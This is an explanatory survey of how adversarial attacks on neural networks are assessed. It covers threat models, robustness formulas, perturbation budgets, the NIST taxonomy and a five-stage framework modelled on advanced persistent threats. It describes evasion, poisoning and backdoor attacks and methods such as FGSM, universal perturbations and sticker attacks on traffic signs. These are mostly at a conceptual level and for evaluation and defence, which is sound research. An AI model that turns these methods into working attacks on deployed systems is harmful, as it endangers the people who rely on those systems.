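# Common frameworks for assessing adversarial attacks on neural networks: threat, robustness and validation

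## What is assessed, and why a common framework was proposed

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate attempt to make the network err, either by altering the inputs it receives or by corrupting the data it learns from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,000 references on such attacks on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Someone deciding whether to put a network into service needs to know how robust the network itself is and how much threat attacks pose to the system that uses it. Researchers proposed shared methods for assessing both, called assessment frameworks, because the answers they had been getting separately did not fit together.

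### How a network learns, and how an attacker makes it err

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a chain of layers in which the first transforms the input, each later one transforms the previous layer's output, and the last produces the network's output, such as a label.

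Training sets the parameters. Engineers collect examples with known answers, say photographs of road signs with the name of each sign, and run them through the network. A loss function turns each output into a number that grows with the error. The training program then computes the gradient, which shows for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds it should arrive close to what Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, write as

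$$\theta^\star = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *f* is the network, θ its parameters, *x* an input, *y* the correct answer and *L* the loss. The formula picks out the parameters that give the smallest total loss over the training examples. Once the network is in use, the parameters stay fixed, and each new input passes through the layers once to produce a decision.

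An attacker can leave the network's parameters alone and compute the gradient for the input instead, which shows which pixels to brighten or darken to increase the loss. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could make a leading image classifier change its answer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong output. Many papers add that the change must be small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) drop that condition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* because, they argue, what matters is that an attacker supplied the input. The definition an assessor chooses matters a good deal to the assessment.

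An evasion attack uses adversarial examples against a trained network without changing the network. A poisoning attack comes earlier, when the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training data so that the network later makes errors. Some poisoning attacks reduce accuracy overall, and others cause errors only on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack combines poisoning and evasion. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the trained network the same pattern to trigger the error. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

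The difference matters in practice because most assessments cover only evasion, and a network can do very well in an evasion test but still carry a backdoor. Yuan and colleagues left training-stage attacks out of their survey for lack of space, and Zhou and colleagues observe that most of the literature also focuses on evasion.

### Robustness is not threat

A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Robustness is how well a network keeps giving correct outputs under the attacks that a stated threat model allows. Threat is how likely an attack on a deployed system is to be tried and to succeed, and how much harm it would do. It is close to what Vassilev and colleagues call risk, which combines how much an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. Robustness can be measured on a laboratory computer, whereas threat depends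 on who would want the system to fail, what easier ways they have to make it fail, and what the rest of the system does with a wrong output.

A standard example in the field is a stop sign altered to make a self-driving car miss a junction. The network that reads the sign may well be fragile. But Gilmer and colleagues point out that a subtle adversarial sign takes effort and expertise to make and may fail on the network in the car, whereas anyone can knock the sign over, which works in every light and from every angle and already happens. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, so by this reasoning the network's fragility adds little to the danger.

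A spam filter could withstand every small change to every message in its test set, and so earn an excellent robustness score, while real attackers still beat it daily. Spammers do not start from a message in the test set and have no reason to keep their changes small. They write whatever they like, sometimes drawing a whole image from scratch, and need only to get the advertisement through.

Other evidence points the same way, though it is weaker than it looks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical against software that detects network intrusions, because outsiders cannot read a deployed detector's gradients and such detectors are not built to answer outsiders' queries. But the same paper calls blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, the most practical attacks in this setting,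 so a small threat from gradient-based attacks does not mean that the overall threat is small. In slides for a 2023 conference, the security researcher Apruzzese reported that he and his colleagues had searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. This is some evidence, but successful evasions may go undiscovered, and a catalogue of reported incidents would miss them.

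Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give qualified support to laboratory measurement. They concede that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to realistic attackers, but add that a network which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. On this view, failing the test is much more informative than passing it. Gilmer and colleagues are more critical, and want anyone who claims a security benefit to begin from a plausible attacker. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise finds it unclear how the standard laboratory assumptions apply to deployed vision systems. None of them disputes that robustness to small changes and security against realistic attackers need to be assessed separately.

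### Two formulas for robustness

Robustness sounds like one quantity, but the literature commonly uses two. Both need a measure of distance *D* between an input *x* and its altered version *x′*. A common choice for images is the largest change to any single pixel. Carlini and colleagues write the first definition, the expected worst-case loss, as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

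The perturbation budget ε is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. Robustness is measured by the network's highest loss on any altered version of an input within that budget, averaged over all inputs. A robust network has a low average.

The other definition is the expected smallest successful perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x'\in A_{x,y}} D(x,x')\Big]$$

*A* is the set of altered versions that count as a success for the attacker, for instance all those that the network misclassifies. The smallest perturbation is measured by finding the distance from each input to the nearest version in *A* and averaging these distances. A higher value means a more robust network. Some papers use the median instead of the average. The worst-case loss instead measures the most damage an attacker can do within a fixed perturbation budget.

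Neither can usually be computed exactly, because checking "every" altered input or finding the "nearest" one would take too much computation. CIFAR-10, a standard set of test pictures, contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, each stored as 3,072 numbers. If an attacker could only raise each number by a fixed amount, lower it by the same amount or leave it alone, the number of possible versions of one picture would have more than 1,400 digits. There are better methods than checking every version, but Gilmer and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all cases in a time that stays manageable as they grow.

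Random sampling also does not help, although it works well for measuring average performance. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but an attacker does not sample at random.

In practice, assessors run an attack and measure how well it succeeds. The attack follows the gradient uphill in small steps and can stop at a point that no small step improves, even if a better point exists elsewhere. If it misses an adversarial example, the network looks more robust than it is, never less. This error has been large, and Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later work had shown to be weaker than first reported.

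### What papers report instead

Most papers report one of two simpler figures, both of which depend on the attack budget. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve their stated goal.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate often do not add up to 100%. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly before any attack, and an attack within the budget turns 450 of those 900 into errors. Robust accuracy is 45%. The attack success rate is 50% if the assessor counts only attacks on pictures the network had right, and 55% if the 100 pictures it already had wrong also count as successes. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on this point, so a gap of five percentage points between two studies may come only from which pictures they count.

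*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines robust accuracy at a given budget as the share of inputs whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than that budget. Plotted for every budget from zero upwards, this share forms a falling curve. A published robust accuracy is the height of the curve at one budget, while the average smallest perturbation is the whole area under it, if inputs that the network misclassifies unaltered count as distance zero. A single point on the curve can mislead because the ranking of defences can change with the budget. When Scionis and colleagues moved the budget away from the customary value on CIFAR-10, using the straight-line distance between images, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

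### Why results could not be compared

Studies differ in more than the budget. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe three kinds of problem. Researchers test on different networks and report different measures, such as the success rate at a fixed budget or the median perturbation. They use attacks that someone rewrote for a public library without checking them against the originals. They also give some attacks far more computing time than others. *AttackBench* (2024) adds that studies do not always use the same subset of test images.

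The rewritten programs may be the most troubling item, because readers cannot detect the problem from a results table. Cinà and colleagues ran APGD, a widely used gradient attack, from two software libraries against the same networks on CIFAR-10. They scored each version by how close it came to the best result from any attack in their pool. One version scored 90.9% and the other 26%. A team using the library with the weaker version would have unknowingly overstated its networks' robustness. Scionis and colleagues note that, under the standard evaluation method, a high robust accuracy may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack, and readers cannot tell which from the figure alone.

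Both papers propose their own benchmark as the remedy, so their authors, some of whom worked on both, have some interest in the diagnosis being accepted. But Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, also conclude that without reliable benchmarks, results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because papers do not share assumptions or methods.

In a 2022 article in *ACM Computing Surveys*, Zhou and colleagues wrote that the lack of standard evaluation methods made it difficult to judge either the real threat of an attack or the robustness of a network. They hoped that a standard would let people assess properties such as robustness more accurately and in less time, and that users would trust the networks more as a result. Their proposal divides an attack into five stages, modelled on long-running, organised computer intrusions.

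AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, had been available since 2020 and became the usual way to test the robustness of image classifiers, so "no standard" was a little too strong even then. However, AutoAttack measures robustness only for a narrow class of attacks and does not estimate threat. Faster and more accurate assessment was still only a hope, and whether any framework achieves it is an empirical question.

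To meet the complaint, a framework must specify the attacker, since a robustness figure has no definite meaning without a budget and a stated level of access to the network. It must also divide the attack into parts, so that an assessor who has tested evasion can see that poisoning remains untested. Two laboratories must be able to repeat its measurement and get the same number, which rules out unchecked attack programs and unequal computing time. The framework must judge threat separately from that measurement, or it will rank the threats from the stop sign and the spam filter in the wrong order. Finally, it needs validation, meaning evidence that it measures what it claims to and gives consistent results. Without that evidence, a common framework could lead everyone to make the same mistake.

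## Specifying the attacker

Suppose a program crops each traffic sign from a car camera's picture and shrinks it to 32 by 32 colour pixels, and a neural network then assigns the sign to one of 40 types. In this invented example, the network correctly labels 960 of 1,000 test pictures when nobody interferes. Nobody can say whether it is robust without a threat model, which describes the attacker. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker who may replace the whole picture will always win.

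A threat model for an evasion attack has to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, as well as how many queries the attacker may make. A query is an input sent to the network to observe its output.

### Goal

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives the particular wrong label *t* that the attacker wants. The set *A* of successful altered inputs is then one of these:

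$$A_{\text{untargeted}}=\{x' : f(x')\neq y\},\qquad A_{\text{targeted}}=\{x' : f(x')=t\}$$

If a classifier distinguishes 40 types of sign, an untargeted attacker can succeed with any of the 39 wrong labels, while a targeted attacker needs one particular label. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so a network should look at least as robust against targeted attacks as against untargeted ones. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh et al., 2019) notes that untargeted adversarial examples are easier to find and harder to defend against. If a paper reports less robustness to targeted attacks, there was probably a problem with its attack. Gilmer and colleagues call this reversal "hardness inversion" and found it in published work.

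Counting any error as a success can also overstate what the attacker has achieved. The maker of a malware detector cares about malicious programs that pass as harmless and may not care about harmless programs flagged as malicious. *The Attack Generator*, by Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, lists more specific attacker goals for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. An attacker might want the network to output the same picture of an empty street whatever the camera sees, or to leave pedestrians out of its output and label the rest of the scene correctly.

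Attacks also differ in scope. An attacker may need a change that works on one picture, on all pictures of a certain kind, such as those taken in snow, or on nearly all pictures. A change that works on every picture also works on any single one, so the one-picture attacker has the easiest task. Most published success rates are hard to interpret without knowing the attack's scope.

### Knowledge, and what may stay secret

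A white-box attacker knows the network's parameters and can compute the gradient exactly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, so the attacks available to it depend largely on which outputs the network returns.

If the network returns scores, such as 83% "stop" and 9% "no entry", the attacker can raise one colour value slightly, see whether the score for "stop" falls, and so estimate the gradient without seeing the network's parameters. If the network returns only the label, a slight change usually has no visible effect, so the attacker needs a different method. The Boundary Attack, the first label-only attack according to Vassilev and colleagues, starts with a picture that the network already misclassifies. It moves the picture closer to the original by taking random steps along the border between two labels and discarding those that do not help. An attacker who cannot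 query the network at all can still train a substitute network, attack that one with full knowledge of it, and hope that the result also fools the target network.

A network should look more robust when the attacker knows less. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the other way round. If a network scores worse against black-box attacks than against white-box attacks, then the white-box attack was poor.

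Papers define "white-box" and "black-box" differently. Carlini and colleagues use "white-box" to mean complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues add the training data, while Dreossi and colleagues require access to the architecture and say the attacker "may" know the parameters. Definitions of "black-box" vary as much. Assion and colleagues split it into four levels, and at the lowest the attacker cannot see any output. An assessor is safer listing what the attacker knows than using either term alone.

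Assessors are supposed to assume that the attacker knows the defence, regardless of what the attacker knows about the parameters. This follows the principle Auguste Kerckhoffs formulated for ciphers in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Gilmer and colleagues show why the order of moves matters. If the attacker's method ignores the defence, the inputs it produces have a fixed statistical pattern, and a defender who collects enough of them can train a network to handle them. But an attacker who sees the defence first can adjust to it, which leaves the defender without a fixed pattern to learn. A test against an uninformed attacker may therefore overstate how well the defence will work in use.

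A defence may keep some information secret from the attacker, as cryptography does with keys. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks, and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for every input meet both conditions, provided the attacker is allowed to know their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because the attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

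By these tests, a network's parameters are a poor secret, because replacing them means training the network again. Vassilev and colleagues also list model extraction among the established attacks, in which an attacker learns about a model by querying it. Gilmer and colleagues still think it can be fair to assume the attacker has limited knowledge in some settings, such as a social media site that bans people at their first forbidden upload. These positions are compatible, because an assessor can assume that the attacker knows which defence is in place but doesn't know the parameters.

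### What the attacker may change, and by how much

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by which inputs they may submit. The most restricted attacker receives a random input and may change it only in ways that no person could detect. A less restricted attacker may change it visibly but must preserve its content, so a photograph of a person must still show that person. Others may choose any input that looks genuine or carries a certain payload, such as working malware. The least restricted attacker may submit anything.

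Most laboratory tests use none of these directly. They give the attacker a random test picture and limit the numerical distance between it and the altered version. Let δ be the list of changes to the picture's values, with each value scaled to run from 0 to 1. Three distances are common:

$$\|\delta\|_0=\#\{i:\delta_i\neq 0\},\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

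The ℓ0 distance is the number of values that changed, regardless of how much each one changed. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value.

An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, a usual choice for 32×32 colour pictures, lets each of a picture's 3,072 values move by 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, or about 0.031. If every value moves by that much, the ℓ2 distance is

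$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 55.43\times 0.0314\approx 1.74$$

Turning a single black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, so the ℓ2 distance is √3, or about 1.73. That is practically the same as the ℓ2 distance of the previous change, which put a faint haze over the whole picture and had an ℓ0 distance of 3,072. The new change is one bright dot, with an ℓ0 distance of 3 and an ℓ∞ distance 32 times the budget.

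This is why a budget in one distance has no equivalent in another. An ℓ2 budget must reach 1.74 to cover everything that the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows, and by then it also allows the white dot. It must shrink to 0.031 to exclude everything that the ℓ∞ budget forbids. At any value in between, such as 0.5, each budget allows some changes that the other forbids. If one classifier keeps 60% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 and another keeps 70% at ℓ2 0.5 (both figures invented), the numbers do not show which is more robust. The ℓ2 distance that a given ℓ∞ budget allows also grows with picture size. At 224×224 pixels, 8/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of about 12.2.

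The threat model also applies to anyone trying to refute the claim. If a defence claims robustness up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, Carlini and colleagues do not count an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 as a break, though they consider it useful to know. On a 32×32 colour image, such an example could have an ℓ2 distance of up to 5.5.

None of the three distances tracks human vision well. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, yet the change is large by all three measures. They also note that pictures at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look almost identical to it or badly damaged. A budget based on these distances can therefore stand in for "a person would not notice" only when it is very small.

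### Number of queries

A white-box attacker doesn't need to query the deployed network, because they can work on a copy. For a black-box attacker, the number of queries can determine whether the attack succeeds. Estimating the gradient by nudging each of 3,072 input values up and then down takes 6,144 queries for a single step. Practical methods need far fewer queries, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent ones usually need under 1,000.

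Large, crude changes can need far fewer attempts than small ones. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across images of handwritten digits and tested them on a well-defended network. The attack used no knowledge of the network, and the median number of attempts before an error was six.

A report of robust accuracy against a black-box attack is incomplete without the query limit, because a network that withstands an attack with 100 queries may fail against one with 1,000. The limit also makes the test relevant to deployed systems, where an operator can slow queries down, charge for them or block the sender. Carlini and colleagues treat limited queries as a kind of limited knowledge, whereas Vassilev and colleagues list query access as a capability. The choice of category matters little as long as evaluators report the limit.

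### The dispute over small changes

Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that used what they call the standard rules, in which the attacker gets a random picture and must keep the altered version within a small distance of the original. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, but found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, for instance, but the viewers also want the stream to get through and will put up with a cropped picture. In most of the cases they considered, subtle changes would help the attacker but would not be necessary.

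One simple objection to these rules is that an attacker who starts from random test pictures can leave them unchanged and wait for one that the network gets wrong anyway. Many defences against small changes cause the network to make more errors on unaltered pictures, so a network with such a defence does worse against this attacker than one without it.

The reply from Carlini and colleagues, that failure against small changes almost certainly carries over to realistic attackers, comes without an experiment but has a sound core. Write *S* for the set of altered inputs open to an attacker. If the realistic attacker can do everything the laboratory attacker can, then

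$$S_{\text{lab}}\subseteq S_{\text{real}}\;\Rightarrow\;\max_{x'\in S_{\text{lab}}}L\big(f(x'),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in S_{\text{real}}}L\big(f(x'),y\big)$$

Giving an attacker more options cannot make the worst case milder. Gilmer and colleagues agree that a stronger attacker can always mimic a weaker one, but realistic attackers are often stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

Someone who uploads an altered picture file to a website can make every small change that the laboratory attacker can, and larger ones too. But the uploader usually doesn't have the parameters of the site's network or unlimited attempts, and so may not find the worst input. Because adversarial examples often transfer between networks, it seems very likely, though not certain, that the uploader can find an input that fools the site's network.

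The case for assuming that an attacker can shift every pixel value by 8/255 looks weaker when the attacker has stickers and a real traffic sign, and cannot alter the camera's whole picture, including the background. In network security, the possible inputs are restricted in another way. Vassilev and colleagues describe two studies of network traffic, phishing and other data, which found that attacks designed for continuous data, such as images, produce infeasible examples in these domains. A detector could therefore fail a laboratory test on inputs that no attacker could send.

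So the reply holds where the realistic attacker has the laboratory attacker's options and knows enough to use them. In other situations, it needs evidence for each case. The reply also applies only to defences that fail. Carlini and colleagues also call work on small budgets a useful exercise towards strong defences, but this would be true for security only if improvements against small changes carried over to other attacks.

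Gilmer and colleagues took the best defence then known for images of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and changed only the background pixels, by any amount they liked. The digits stayed perfectly readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. One defence on one easy dataset is too little to generalise from, and the defence's designers had never claimed it would resist such an attack. Still, the result shows that a network can be highly robust under one threat model and have no robustness under another that is, if anything, easier to motivate.

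The two camps overlap more than the argument suggests, since Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers. In the earlier one, he separately argues that research on small changes is useful basic science and that the choice of defence should depend on how often attackers appear. That frequency is part of the threat, and a distance budget does not specify it. In a comparison reproduced in the paper, one defence beats an undefended network only if attackers who follow the test's rules are present at least 7.1% of the time.

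### Attempts to standardise the specification

The most official taxonomy is NIST AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues. NIST (2019) circulated a draft of an earlier taxonomy for comment that October and later replaced it. The first full edition of AI 100-2 appeared in January 2024, according to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*. The latest edition is from March 2025.

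One taxonomy describes attacks on networks that classify or predict by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, corrupt its outputs (an integrity violation, which includes evasion) or extract private information. The capabilities include query access and control of the training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use and the source code. The taxonomy also specifies whether the attacker can choose the labels of poisoned training examples, which it calls the "label limit". A separate taxonomy for generative systems such as chatbots adds misuse as a fourth goal.

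NIST gives each class of attack an identifier so that laboratories can check that they mean the same attack. Evasion is NISTAML.022, and black-box evasion is NISTAML.025. NIST's web page for the edition by Vassilev and colleagues lists an error on page x, where the index of attacks begins, so it is worth checking for corrections before copying identifiers.

The taxonomy is voluntary. It explains the three distances but does not set a budget or a query limit, and it does not recommend an acceptable level of risk because that depends on the application. Two laboratories could therefore both follow it and still publish results that can't be compared.

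Dreossi and colleagues aim for mathematical precision instead. They treat the attack as a problem in formal verification, the branch of computer science that checks whether a system meets a specification in a given environment. The network is the system, the attacker is the environment and robustness is the specification. The network fails at an input *x* if some altered input *x\** meets three constraints:

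1. *x\** belongs to a set of admissible inputs, for example pictures whose values all lie between 0 and 1.
2. The distance between *x* and *x\** is at most α.
3. The network's behaviour changes by at least β, or in the way the attacker wants.

An attacker who looks for the smallest α that still causes the error finds the smallest successful perturbation, while one who holds α fixed and makes β as large as possible finds the worst-case loss. The two common definitions of robustness are therefore two uses of one form. Dreossi and colleagues fit a range of published attacks into it, including some that use changes such as brightness or occlusion instead of pixel noise. The form makes an attack's assumptions explicit, and a paper that omits one of the three constraints has not specified its attacker. But the form excludes poisoning and has no term for the number of queries.

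Assion and colleagues, who worked at the testing company neurocat and at Volkswagen, use the specification to build attacks. They describe an attack as an optimisation problem plus a method for solving it, and assemble the problem from exchangeable parts. In a typical case the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta\in S}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,y_i^{\text{tar}}\big)+\gamma\,\|\delta\|_p$$

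*S* is now the set of changes the attacker can make. The loss *L* measures how far the network's output is from the one the attacker wants, *y*^tar. Averaging over *N* pictures sets the scope, and the last term penalises conspicuous changes, with weight γ. Replacing any one part gives a new attack. The lists contain four kinds of target, three scopes and four ways of being inconspicuous. That makes 48 combinations, although some options overlap and some combinations may not make sense.

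To test the idea, they modified an existing attack on a network that labels street scenes. Changing the target produced an attack that made pedestrians appear larger in the network's output, and so perhaps closer. Changing the measure of conspicuousness produced one that erased pedestrians from the output by slightly warping the image instead of adding noise. They present sample pictures, each from an attack on a single image, but no success rates, so the experiments show that the parts can be swapped but reveal little about how strong the resulting attacks are. Having more attacks would also make results harder to compare unless laboratories agreed on which ones to run.

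### A full threat model for the traffic-sign classifier

The invented classifier needs two threat models because the attacker a laboratory can easily simulate differs from the one who might stand at a junction. All the limits below are invented except the customary 8/255.

| | Laboratory attacker | Roadside attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | A stop sign read as a speed-limit sign |
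| Starting point | A random picture from the test set | A real stop sign of the attacker's choice |
| Scope | One picture at a time | One set of stickers for the car's whole approach |
| Knowledge of the network | Architecture, parameters and training data | Final labels only, as shown on the dashboard of the same car model |
| Knowledge of the defence | Full, except for random numbers drawn afresh for each picture | The same |
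| Permitted change | Every value in the picture file | Stickers on the sign, covering at most 50 of the picture's 1,024 pixels |
| Budget | ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 | Any printable colour within the stickers |
| Queries | Unlimited | 500 |

In NIST's terms, both attackers control the inputs at the time of use, but not the training data, the model or the source code. A good result against both would therefore leave poisoning and backdoors untested.

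The stickers can change 150 values by as much as the full range, giving an ℓ2 distance of up to 12.2, seven times the laboratory attacker's maximum. But they cannot change the other 974 pixels, all of which the laboratory attacker may alter. Because each attacker can make changes that the other cannot, the classifier's robust accuracy against one gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often the other will succeed.

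## Five attack stages modelled on advanced persistent threats

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and may change, but not the steps needed to carry out the attack. To make a network misread a sign, the roadside attacker has to find out why the network is fragile, compute sticker colours that fool it, make them work on a network with unknown parameters, print them, and keep passers-by from noticing. Zhou and colleagues built their framework on a similar division of the work, which they took from computer security, where analysts describe large intrusions as a series of stages.

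### The intrusion model

An advanced persistent threat is a long, organised intrusion into an organisation's computers, or the group that carries it out. In NIST's online glossary, the term means a group that has great expertise and resources, attacks by several routes (including physical ones and deception), pursues its goal over a long period and adapts when defenders resist. Zhou and colleagues use the term for the attack itself and give the example of Stuxnet, the malware that hit Iran's nuclear programme.

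Their model has five stages. An invented intrusion at a waterworks would go like this:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The intruders learn about the target, for instance which websites its engineers visit.
2. **Establishing a foothold.** They plant malware on one of those websites and so get into an engineer's laptop.
3. **Lateral movement.** From the laptop they work their way through the internal network to the computers that control the pumps.
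4. **Impediment.** They stop the pumps.
5. **Post-impediment.** They keep stopping the pumps until someone ends the attack, or they delete their tools and the logs and leave.

Zhou and colleagues took their five-stage model from a 2019 survey by Adel Alshamrani and colleagues. The model covers both data theft and damage to infrastructure, according to *Investigation of Advanced Persistent Threats Network-based Tactics, Techniques and Procedures* (2025). In the version for data theft, which appears in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (2019) and *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2025), the intruders copy data out of the organisation at the fourth stage. Zhou and colleagues chose damage for this stage, which suits evasion attacks because the attacker wants a wrong output. But their scheme therefore has no stage for theft, such as extracting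 a copy of the neural network or finding out whose records were used to train it. They leave a joint framework for security and privacy to future work.

### The five counterparts

Each stage of an intrusion corresponds to a stage of an attack on a neural network, and each attack stage has a matching group of defences.

| Stage | Intrusion | Attack on a network | Methods placed there | Matching defences |
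|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Vulnerability analysis: learn why networks are fragile | Theorems; studies of data and features | Certification: prove that no allowed change alters the output |
| 2 | Establishing a foothold | Crafting: produce adversarial examples by general methods | Optimisation, gradient steps, picture-generating networks | Training-based: train the network to resist |
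| 3 | Lateral movement | Post-crafting: reach more pictures, unknown networks or unusual architectures | Universal changes, transfer, queries, model-specific attacks | Purification: clean the input or modify the architecture |
| 4 | Impediment | Practical application: succeed under the conditions of a real task | Attacks on images, video, text, program code and speech | Application-specific: exploit features of the task |
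| 5 | Post-impediment | Revisiting imperceptibility: make the change harder to notice | Moving pixels, grouping changes, altering the lighting | Detection: recognise altered inputs |

**Vulnerability analysis** corresponds to reconnaissance because in both the attacker learns about weaknesses to make later attacks more successful. Zhou and colleagues place four studies in this stage. One, by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues, uses concentration of measure, a property of some high-dimensional spaces. Let *E* be the set of inputs that a network gets wrong, and *E_b* the set of inputs within a distance *b* of some member of *E*. In a concentrated space, *E_b* contains nearly all inputs even when *E* and *b* are small.

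The effect is easiest to calculate for pictures made of pure noise. Suppose each of a picture's 3,072 values came independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A classical inequality then gives

$$P(E_b)\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P(E))+b\big)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution below *z*. If a network errs on 4% of inputs, as the traffic-sign classifier does, then at least 96% of all inputs lie within a straight-line distance of 3.5 of an error. Two such pictures are typically about 78 apart, so 3.5 is a short step, and no training method could lengthen it without lowering the error rate. Photographs of signs are not noise, however, and the theorem applies to them only if they form a concentrated space too.

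**Crafting** produces the first adversarial examples, which Zhou and colleagues compare to a successful entry into the target. The simplest method here is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once and then moves every value of the picture by the full budget ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. This works because many changes, each too small to see, add up. Suppose the network's score for a label were a weighted sum of the picture's values. Moving every value by ε in the harmful direction would change the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. If the weights had an average size of 0.1 (an invented figure), a budget of 8/255 would move the score of a 32×32 colour picture, which has 3,072 values, by about 9.6.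 The same step on a single value would move it by only 0.003.

FGSM is fast but often fails. Zhou and colleagues reproduce results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which one undefended network kept 33.2% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under two slower attacks, DeepFool and C&W. This stage also includes projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps within the budget.

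**Post-crafting** extends an attack in two directions. Attackers can broaden it to more pictures or to networks they cannot inspect, or they can exploit a particular architecture, such as a network that processes graphs. Zhou and colleagues liken this to intruders who spread from the first computer to others. A universal perturbation is a good example. It is a single change δ that fools the network on most pictures:

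$$P_x\big(f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\big)\ge 1-\zeta,\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

Here ζ is the share of pictures on which the attacker accepts failure. The attacker starts with δ at zero and works through a set of pictures. Whenever a picture plus δ still gets its original label, the attacker computes the smallest further change that pushes it across the border to another label, adds that change to δ, and shrinks δ if it exceeds the budget. The process continues until adding δ changes the labels of the required share of pictures. This attack builds on the previous stage because DeepFool, a crafting method, finds short steps across a border.

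**Practical application** covers attacks that must work in a real task. Zhou and colleagues compare it to impediment because in both the attacker wants an actual effect. Hiromu Yakura and Jun Sakuma wanted an altered recording to fool a speech recogniser after a loudspeaker had played it into a room. Echoes and background noise usually spoil the alteration, so they simulated these distortions while computing it. Altering one recording took several hours, but a later method by other researchers reduced this to minutes. When the input is program code, an attacker who imitates another programmer's style must still produce a valid program.

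**Revisiting imperceptibility** has the aim of staying undetected, which it shares with intruders who erase their traces. The methods here replace the usual distance measures, which track human vision badly. One of them, stAdv, moves pixels slightly and leaves their colours alone. For a sideways shift by a fraction *a* of a pixel, the new value at position *u* is

$$x'(u)=(1-a)\,x(u)+a\,x(u+1)$$

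When pixels shift both horizontally and vertically, each new value blends four neighbours. Where a black pixel borders a white one, a quarter-pixel shift raises the black pixel's value from 0 to 0.25. That is about eight times the customary ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, although few people would notice the edge move. An assessor who tests only within the ℓ∞ budget would miss this attack.

### The defences and their ratings

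Engineers apply certification and training-based defences before they deploy the network, whereas purification acts on each input as it arrives. In adversarial training, the most common training-based defence, engineers craft adversarial examples, label them correctly and add them to the training data. PixelDefend, a purification defence, searches for a picture close to the input to which a model of normal pictures assigns a higher probability, and passes that picture to the network instead.

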